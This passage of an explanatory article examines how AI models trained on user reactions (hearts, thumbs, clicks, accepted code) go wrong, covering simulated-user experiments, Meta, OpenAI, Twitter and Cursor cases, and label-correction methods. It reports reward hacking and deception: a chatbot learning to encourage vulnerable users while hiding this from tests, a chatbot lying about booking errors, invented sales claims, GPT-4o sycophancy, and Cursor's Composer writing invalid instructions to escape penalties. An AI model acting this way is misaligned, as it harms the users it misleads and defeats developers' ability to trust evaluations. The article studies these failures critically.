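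These simulated users all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking support, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of vulnerable users approve of encouragement and 20% approve of sensible advice, while for everyone else the figures are 10% and 80%.

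| Policy | Average approval with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Advises everyone sensibly | 78.8% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 80.2% |

Sensible advice gets much higher approval when the chatbot can't tell users apart, but when it can, targeting the vulnerable ones raises approval by another 1.4 points. A developer would see a slightly better average rating and no change in most conversations. In the experiment, standard tests for flattery and toxicity also often failed to detect the change.

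The vulnerable users were easy to recognise, though. The researchers had another model write backgrounds implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions. Real people seldom introduce themselves this way, but a real chatbot may have months of conversations with someone to learn from.

### Simulated customers, voters and followers

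*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of training with simulated sales, votes and social media engagement. Two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose between two messages. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred, and in one version also on the reasons the audience gave. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged problems.

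The paper reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. The table gives the absolute rates for the version that also learned from reasons.

| Problem flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
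| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The 188.6% increase is Qwen's rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In the same test, Llama's disinformation fell. Qwen's false sales claims rose by 40%, but only from about 9 pitches to about 13. Its trained version won only 50.5% of simulated sales against the original, which is almost no sales advantage.

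Such low rates are also hard to measure. El and Zou checked each of their five tests by hand on ten flagged and ten unflagged messages. If a test wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, checking ten unflagged examples would almost certainly not reveal the problem, and those mistakes alone would account for all of Qwen's original rate. Such errors would affect the populism figures less because those rates are much higher, but it is more debatable whether populism is a fault at all.

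The simulated customers couldn't detect the false claims because they saw only the two pitches. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model added that the case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Naming a specific material probably made the pitch sound better.

### How far simulated people can stand in for real ones

Simulations are well suited to showing that a certain kind of feedback *can* produce a certain behaviour. In the booking experiment, the chatbot learned to lie without being told to, simply because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't check. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the share of vulnerable users, which would be difficult and often unethical with real people.

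A simulation can't show how common such feedback is. Williams and colleagues wrote the behaviour of their vulnerable users into the simulator's instructions, so the experiment shows what a chatbot does if such users exist. They argue that a few real users responding this way would be enough to cause harm, which seems likely. But they chose the 2% share of vulnerable users themselves, and the amount of harm in a real product would depend on the actual share and on how easily the chatbot could identify those users.

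Results can also depend on how researchers describe the simulated people. El and Zou repeated their experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. False sales claims still rose by an average of 18%, and populism by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. GPT-4o-mini simulated both audiences, so changing the description was enough to remove two of the five effects.

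El and Zou ran one test with people, showing them pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the 55.9% predicted by simulation. The match is encouraging but partly lucky, since a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

The test also covered only one of the four trained sales models, which had one of the two largest simulated gains. It measured only people's first impressions, not whether they would have noticed a false claim or minded it later. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented facts, which might reduce the problem. A customer who receives a plastic watch case after reading that it was silicone can return it and leave a one-star review, but that helps only if the company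 trains the model on returns and reviews as well as sales.

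## Results from deployed products

Companies that train models on their users' reactions can see what happens when people use those models. The most reliable evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version of a product to one random group of users and the old version to another. If the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference. A company's account of what went wrong after a launch is weaker evidence, because several things have usually changed at once and outsiders can't check the explanation.

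| Product | Borrowed label | Kind of evidence | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's general chatbot | Heart reactions | A/B test on users | Heart reactions |
| Facebook's ad-writing tool | Clicks | A/B test on advertisers | Clicks per view |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 update | Thumbs up and down | Company's account afterwards | No figures published |
| Twitter's feed | Replies, retweets, viewing time | Outside study comparing two feeds for each user | What users said they wanted to see |
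| Cursor's code completion | Accepted suggestions | Company's before-and-after figures | Accepted suggestions |
| Cursor's coding agent | Users' responses to its work | A/B test, size not given | Edits kept, complaints |
| Meta's AI characters | Thumbs up, continued chats | A/B tests on users | Engagement |

Only the Twitter study's main results come from asking people what they thought. The other outcomes are all measures of behaviour, and most are close to the label used in training.

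### Training a chatbot on hearts

Users of Meta AI, a general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on these reactions and tested the results on its users.

Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. Users who hearted a 10 percentage point larger share of replies had 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This may be because cheerful people both give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts did cause people to return, Meta's largest increase, from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

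The reward model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Given up to ten turns of conversation and a reply, it predicted whether the reply would get a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples, chosen so that 10% had hearts. On 5,000 later conversations its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Han and colleagues then checked whether the model could predict how users would respond to new versions of the chatbot. They took ten versions that Meta had already tested on users, had each one answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the model's predicted chance of a heart for each version. The correlation between these averages and the changes in the live heart rate was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is still strong. None of these versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

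The reward model was much worse at judging other things. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, even though some hearts in the data went to answers that users took to be correct. It also gave low scores to some valid refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal. (LMArena's voters disliked refusals too.) Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples with a safety classifier, but this hardly helped, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract them.

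Using single yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons seems to have been a smaller problem. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

To test how the Love reward affects a policy, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, giving that reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators' comparisons. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

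| Measure | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no Love reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the increases in hearts are roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. These are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned whole users to versions, so a few people who send a lot of hearts could noticeably change a group's total.

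The paper says helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little for Bradley–Terry scores, since adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% fall into 2%. If the version without the Love reward scored 0.25 higher on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that annotators would prefer its reply over the one from the most Love-trained version 56% of the time. For the 0.07 gap, they would prefer it 52% of the time. The loss was therefore modest on this measure, which is a reward model's estimate and doesn't come from users.

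The goodbyes are easier to see. When one user kept typing gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye after every message. In another conversation, a Love-trained version answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

Han and colleagues traced this to the training data. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Somebody who hearts "Bye, have a lovely evening!" may be grateful for a recipe the chatbot gave five messages earlier, but the label is attached to the goodbye. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the Love reward. This fits the same explanation, because a question keeps the conversation going.

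Goodbyes can account for only a small part of the extra hearts, though. The word "bye" appeared in about 2 more replies in every 100. If those replies were twice as likely as others to get a heart, the total would rise by about 2%, far less than the actual 28%. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed throughout. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may want a warmer tone. The trial doesn't show whether they do, because Meta reports nothing else about how satisfied those users were.

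The reward model also continued to predict hearts reasonably well. Its average prediction rose by 18% and 33% for the two Love-trained versions, both within the margins of error for the actual increases. A developer who checked only whether hearts increased as predicted would have concluded that everything was working. The error was treating a heart at the end of a conversation as a rating of the last reply.

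### Clicks on advertisements

Training a reward model on data collected for another purpose works better when the recorded behaviour is close to what the developer wants. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model behind a tool that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser enters text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can select up to five versions to run.

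Before Meta launched the tool, many advertisers already wrote several texts for the same advertisement and let Meta test them. Jiang and colleagues turned these texts into about 7 million pairs with the same image, title and targeting but different main text. The text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) counted as the winner. They also trained a model to predict each text's click-through rate separately, but it was worse at telling similar texts apart.

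This design removes much of the hidden context that affects forum votes, because an attractive photograph or a famous brand helps both texts equally. A missing click is also easier to interpret than a missing heart, because an advertiser who wants clicks learns something useful from every person who scrolls past.

The pairs still contain errors. Each text had at least 2,000 views, or around 60 clicks at a typical click rate of about 3%. If one text has a true click rate of 3.1% and the other 3.3%, the better text will win only about 64% of the time after 2,000 views each. Meta's system also shows the text that seems to be doing best more often, so the two texts may have reached somewhat different people. The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, which is less surprising given how noisy the labels are.

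Jiang and colleagues used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already learned to imitate rewritten advertisements. Training tended to make the texts too long, so they subtracted a penalty for each token in addition to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. After enough training, the reward kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. They chose a version from before that point using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

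A ten-week A/B test in early 2024 then gave half of 34,849 US advertisers the new model and half the model trained only by imitation. Click-through was 6.7% higher with the new model (about 3.3%, up from 3.1%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%. A simpler comparison of total clicks and views gave an increase of 13%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

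Better wording may not fully explain the 6.7% increase in click-through. Advertisers with the new model made about the same number of advertisements but created 18.5% more variations. This gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, which could raise click-through even if the average text were no better. The 6.7% is therefore the effect of having the new model, including how advertisers used it.

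Advertisers also compete for the same readers. Someone who clicks on one shoe shop's ad may be less likely to click on another's, so some of the extra clicks might otherwise have gone to advertisers in the other group. If every advertiser used the new model, total clicks might rise by less than the test suggests.

Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks rather than sales. They acknowledge in a footnote that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. An advertisement that makes readers curious without telling them the price could attract many clicks from people who leave as soon as they see it. The trial also did not measure whether the advertisements were accurate or whether readers were glad they clicked. The result is good evidence that training on clicks produces more clicks,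 and somewhat weaker evidence that it helps advertisers.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a worse result with thumbs ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

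In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

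OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately but that several may have contributed in combination, though the episode is often blamed on thumbs ratings alone. In a made-up example of how changes can combine, the main signal scores a frank reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. One change gives the thumbs signal 20% of the total weight, and another halves the main signal's preference for frankness. The frank reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both.

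| Changes made | Main signal's push towards frankness | Thumbs signal's push towards flattery | Reply with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | Frank |
| Thumbs signal added | 0.16 | 0.10 | Frank |
| Main signal's preference halved | 0.10 | 0 | Frank |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.10 | Flattering |

When two changes cause flattery only in combination, a developer who tests them one at a time will approve both. Removing either one fixes the problem, so there is no single correct share of the flattery to attribute to the thumbs data. OpenAI could still have learned a lot by training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, alongside different combinations of the other changes. It has published no such comparison and no figures on how much more sycophantic the model became.

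According to OpenAI, the standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive response from users.

That A/B test was a weak safeguard against this fault. OpenAI says it uses thumbs ratings in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the bias that enters the reward also makes the finished model look popular. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how it should behave.

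OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs ratings. It still described them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### What engagement selects

Companies' own tests seldom measure whether users would choose differently if asked, but an outside study of Twitter did. In 2023, Twitter's standard feed ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or spend at least two minutes on a post. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that people wrote the candidates.

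In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen in the standard feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The study compares what the two feeds select. It can't show how using either feed affects people over time, because participants weren't randomly assigned to use one or the other.

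| Difference from the most recent tweets | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users want to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author is angry (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author is angry (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

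Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more than unranked ones, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, ranking by engagement did worse than no ranking. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site, and a company that looked only at that result would have considered the feed an improvement. But people may reply to a tweet that infuriates them even if they would have preferred not to see it.

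Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences therefore removes some of what people regret seeing, but it can also remove views they disagree with.

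The third feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. People may also tell researchers that they want calm, informative posts because that sounds better than saying they enjoy arguments. Even so, the finding about political tweets is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement simply reveals what people want.

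### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers give more useful feedback when they decide whether to keep a piece of code. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes using these decisions as the reward, with no separate reward model.

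In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The developer can move this threshold by changing the two numbers, and so decide how many unwanted suggestions to tolerate for each useful one. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size. Otherwise, the policy could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting mostly closing brackets.

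Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would accept about 30. Programmers therefore got roughly the same number of useful suggestions with fewer interruptions. These are Cursor's own before-and-after figures, and the company doesn't describe a randomised test.

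Developers also have to choose what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it, the system has already counted it as rejected. That could teach a policy to prefer code that looks right at a glance.

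Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, its agent for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, edits that remained in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which could by itself make users less dissatisfied.

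Cursor's model Composer has to write an instruction in a particular format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the instruction was invalid. Training then made Composer write invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not count against it. This is an unusual form of selection bias, because the model itself controlled which of its attempts received a label. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid instructions as failures.

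In the second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often the right response to a vague request, but the reward didn't limit how often it asked them. The share of replies containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the formula.

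Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users are trying to finish their work. That seems right for an agent that stops editing code, because programmers notice and complain. The argument seems weaker for code that works but has a security hole. If a user keeps such an edit, it counts as a success, and the problem may not surface until long after the next training run.

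### How developers use these signals in 2026

Developers now disagree about whether to train directly on such reactions. Cursor does, and treats each exploit as a fault to repair. But a team at Meta working on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger calls models that predict user signals "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL" (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The team's paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, describes 15 versions of the underlying model and five kinds of user signal, including hearts, thumbs and whether a user sends another message within 10 minutes.

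They give four reasons. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the reward model learned to prefer long answers over questions. Thumbs-ups were also common at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes, which also explains the goodbyes in Meta's other chatbot. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the reply. Finally, the model relied too heavily on how happy the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

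Thumbs data discouraged clarifying questions at Meta, and a reward based on edits produced too many of them in Cursor's Composer, but neither label recorded whether a question was worth asking.

Differences between uses can cause problems even though the policy only chooses among replies to the same prompt, because a reply can change what a conversation is about. If romantic role-play attracts more positive reactions, a policy could earn a higher reward by steering an ordinary chat towards it. A reward model that gets most of its accuracy from recognising the topic may also have learned very little about what makes one reply better than another.

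Meta's team kept two of the signals, continued conversation and thumbs-up, but only to help rank candidate replies when selecting examples for the next model to imitate. The main reward comes from trained annotators who compare replies. This limits how far the policy can move towards replies that the user-signal models score highly, but it doesn't remove those models' errors. For instance, a dissatisfied user can still send a second message within 10 minutes.

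Nie and colleagues also describe a failed release, version 12. On conversations sampled from users, a reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, it did so 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, use per active user fell 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now tries to keep such win rates below 65%. The team doesn't report a version trained identically except for the user signals, so this failure is evidence against optimizing too hard for any reward, and weaker evidence about thumbs or continued chats in particular.

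Some unwanted habits don't come from the reward. When the team removed every emoji from the reward model's input, the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply over 120 training steps. The policy was probably copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. A developer who sees more hearts or goodbyes in a chatbot's replies should check the prompts as well as the labels.

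One weakness of annotators' comparisons is that they can become outdated. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators' choices in live conversations only 50% to 51% of the time over the next three months, about the same as guessing. Accuracy recovered when the team added the new comparisons. Labels collected for other purposes have an advantage here because new ones keep arriving.

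Meta was still trying to increase engagement after it moved the signals out of the main reward. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the A/B tests measured how often and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the model they replaced. The best increased how often people used the characters by 8.8%, and another increased how much they used them by 19.4%. The tests were randomised, on a platform with millions of users, and they show that the characters became more engaging. They don't distinguish users who enjoyed the extra time from users who had meant to stop sooner.

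## Tests of methods for correcting the labels

Developers can't tell from reactions alone whether people stayed silent because they disliked a reply, so they need other information to correct borrowed labels. Some researchers get it by rearranging what users see, and others by collecting a small set of better labels. One team instead decided that certain votes were wrong and reversed them.

### Weighting clicks by the chance that someone looked

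Propensity weighting makes each recorded case stand in for similar cases that left no record. If $p_i$ is the probability of observing case $i$, the case counts as $1/p_i$ cases:

$$\text{estimated total} = \sum_{i\ \text{observed}} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. Everyone looks at the first result, which suits 30% of them, and a quarter look at the fourth, which suits 60%. If people click every result they see and like, the first gets 300 clicks and the fourth gets 150. Dividing each count by the share of people who looked at that result (1 and 0.25) gives 300 and 600, the number of people each result would have satisfied if everyone had seen both.

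Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use this idea to train search rankings. They judge a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total is better, and estimate that total from old clicks:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clicked results}} \frac{\text{position in the new ranking}}{p_{\text{position when clicked}}}$$

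Here $n$ is the number of searches. If people see a relevant result with probability $p$, it adds its new position divided by $p$ in a share $p$ of searches and nothing in the rest, so on average it adds exactly its new position. This works only if every relevant result had some chance of being seen, because no weight can recover a good answer that nobody scrolled down to.

The developer still has to find $p$. This is difficult, according to *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018), because a log records clicks but doesn't show separately whether someone looked at a result and whether they found it relevant. The search engine can solve this by randomly choosing some pages and swapping the first result with, say, the fourth before showing them. If the result that normally comes first gets clicks in 40% of searches at the top and 10% in fourth place, people are a quarter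 as likely to look at fourth place as at first, because the result hasn't changed. The developer needs only these ratios, since multiplying every $p$ by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best.

Shuffling the whole page would give the same information, but users would get much worse results. Swaps worsen the results less, and the search engine has to make them on only a small part of its traffic.

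The method assumes that the chance of looking at a result depends only on its position. People also click on results that turn out to be useless, but this doesn't distort the correction if they do so equally often at every position they look at. The eye-tracking study described earlier casts doubt on that condition, because students seemed to trust whatever Google put first. The weights would still be right if trust multiplied every result's clicks at the top by the same amount, since the swaps would measure that effect along with attention, but they would be wrong if trust mainly increased clicks on poor results.

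### From simulated clicks to real ones

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel first tested the method with artificial clicks on search results that people had rated by hand. About a third of these clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the model trained on weighted clicks came to perform almost as well as one trained on all the hand ratings, while a model trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved.

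With few clicks, however, the unweighted model did better. In the simulation, people looked at the tenth result 10% of the time, so weighting made a single mistaken click there count as ten. The usual remedy is clipping, which raises every probability below some threshold to that threshold. Clipping brings back some of the bias but makes the estimates steadier. Overestimating the small probabilities generally did little harm, but underestimating them could make the results worse.

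They then tested the method on a working search engine for scientific articles, training on 21 days of clicks and estimating the probabilities from 7 days of randomly swapped results. The new ranking significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned one in a test that mixed results from both on the same page and compared their clicks. That comparison alone can't separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of learning from clicks.

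Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) made the more direct comparison in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, using logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu and separate expert judgements of the results of about 7,000 searches. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but didn't consistently improve rankings as measured by the experts' judgements. The choice of loss function and input features made a much larger difference. The corrections should have helped, because many results had appeared in different positions for the same search, and comparing those positions showed a strong advantage for the top of the page.

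The dataset's creators had reported similarly disappointing results, but their experiment was less convincing. Hager and colleagues found that ranking the search results at random scored higher than any of the creators' models, and that the creators had used a preset estimate of position bias instead of measuring Baidu's.

Position is a good predictor of clicks, so a model that accounts for it can predict clicks better without learning more about relevance. The experts may also have valued things that users didn't. At best, correcting for position recovers what people would have clicked if they had looked at everything, which may still differ from the target preference.

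Chatbot reactions are harder to correct this way. A search engine can move a result without changing its text, but people give hearts to a farewell partly because it is a farewell, and rearranging the screen can't remove that effect. If a company asked a random sample of users to rate a reply, it would know each user's chance of being asked, but not their chance of answering.

### Estimating both factors from the same reactions

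Random swaps are inconvenient, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid them. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) proposes using ordinary clicks to learn the ranking at the same time as the chance that a user looks at each result. Wang and colleagues attempt something similar for chatbots with ImplicitRM, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

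ImplicitRM sorts each prompt-reply pair into one of four groups by whether the user liked the reply and whether they were inclined to act. The user copies the reply only if both are true. For example, the current estimates for a reply might be a 50% chance that the user likes it and a 40% chance that they are inclined to act.

| Liked the reply? | Inclined to act? | Copy recorded? | Share of all cases | Share of cases without a copy |
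|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% | – |
| Yes | No | No | 30% | 37.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 20% | 25% |
| No | No | No | 30% | 37.5% |

When a user doesn't copy a response, ImplicitRM treats this as 37.5% of a like and 62.5% of a dislike, whereas the usual loss would treat it as a definite dislike. One small network estimates liking and another estimates the user's inclination to act. Training alternates between calculating the group shares from the networks' current estimates and using those shares to update the networks.

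Wang and colleagues' proof that this removes the bias requires the estimates to be right, and alternating between them doesn't guarantee that. In the table, users copy the reply 20% of the time, which the model predicts exactly. After another round, the estimated share who like it is the 20% who copied plus 37.5% of the other 80%, which is 50% again. Starting from an 80% chance of liking and a 25% chance of acting would also have predicted a 20% copy rate. Another round would then have returned 80%, so the alternating procedure can settle on either answer.

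A real network estimates many replies at once, so its structure, starting point or underlying language model may push it towards one answer. None of these is evidence about what users liked. In most of the tests, the underlying model was an existing reward model, which had already learned something about preferences from other data.

### What the ImplicitRM tests simulated

The tests used three public datasets in which every reply had a rating. Wang and colleagues converted the ratings to likes and dislikes, hid some of the likes, and checked how well each method predicted the original labels. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

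| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reaction counts as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other existing methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Existing methods already achieved most of ImplicitRM's improvement over the uncorrected model, and some had lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected model also shrank as reactions became more common. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ fell from about 0.65 when 10% of likes were visible to about 0.10 when 90% were.

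More importantly, every liked reply in the simulation had the same chance of a visible reaction, whether it was a factual answer or a friendly remark. Users who liked a reply were always inclined to act, and the researchers then hid likes at random to control how many were visible. Users who disliked a reply were inclined to act half the time, but this had no effect on the recorded data because users in this model never copy a reply they dislike.

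The method was invented to handle differences between kinds of reply, but the tests leave those differences out. Without them, as explained earlier, an uncorrected reward model can still rank replies correctly, though its scores are too low. $R^2$ penalises the low scores even though they wouldn't change which of two replies a policy chooses.

Training a policy is a better test of whether the order improved. Wang and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two chatbots. An AI judge then rated the Qwen2.5 chatbot's replies to one set of harmful requests. It rated 92.6% of them safe when the reward model was trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 90.6% for the best alternative and 83.8% for no correction. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100%. These results don't show whether the chatbots also became more reluctant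 to answer harmless questions.

### A few clean labels

ImplicitRM assumes that a recorded reaction always means approval. In October 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, proposed a method that allows errors in both directions. It estimates two error rates for each reply: $\mu$, the chance that a good reply gets a bad label, and $\nu$, the chance that a bad reply gets a good one. If $r$ is 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one, the corrected label is

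$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With $\mu$ at 0.3 and $\nu$ at 0.1, the method changes a good label to 1.5 and a bad one to −0.17. These values average out to the correct labels. A good reply gets 1.5 with probability 0.7 and −0.17 with probability 0.3, for an average of 1, and a bad reply averages 0. The method corrects the training loss in the same way.

Pan and colleagues accept that error rates generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so they add a small set of labels that they treat as clean. Their method pairs noisy examples with clean ones to minimize the total difference between them, which depends on how much the texts differ and how much the corrected label differs from the clean one. It then adjusts the estimated error rates to reduce that total, so that corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar texts. The method fails if the model represents two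 replies as similar but people would judge them differently.

The tests used the same three datasets as ImplicitRM. Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied with another reward model's prediction for each reply. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated replies, so 5% is at most about 1,850 labels. The table again gives $R^2$.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
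|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best existing method without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best existing method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

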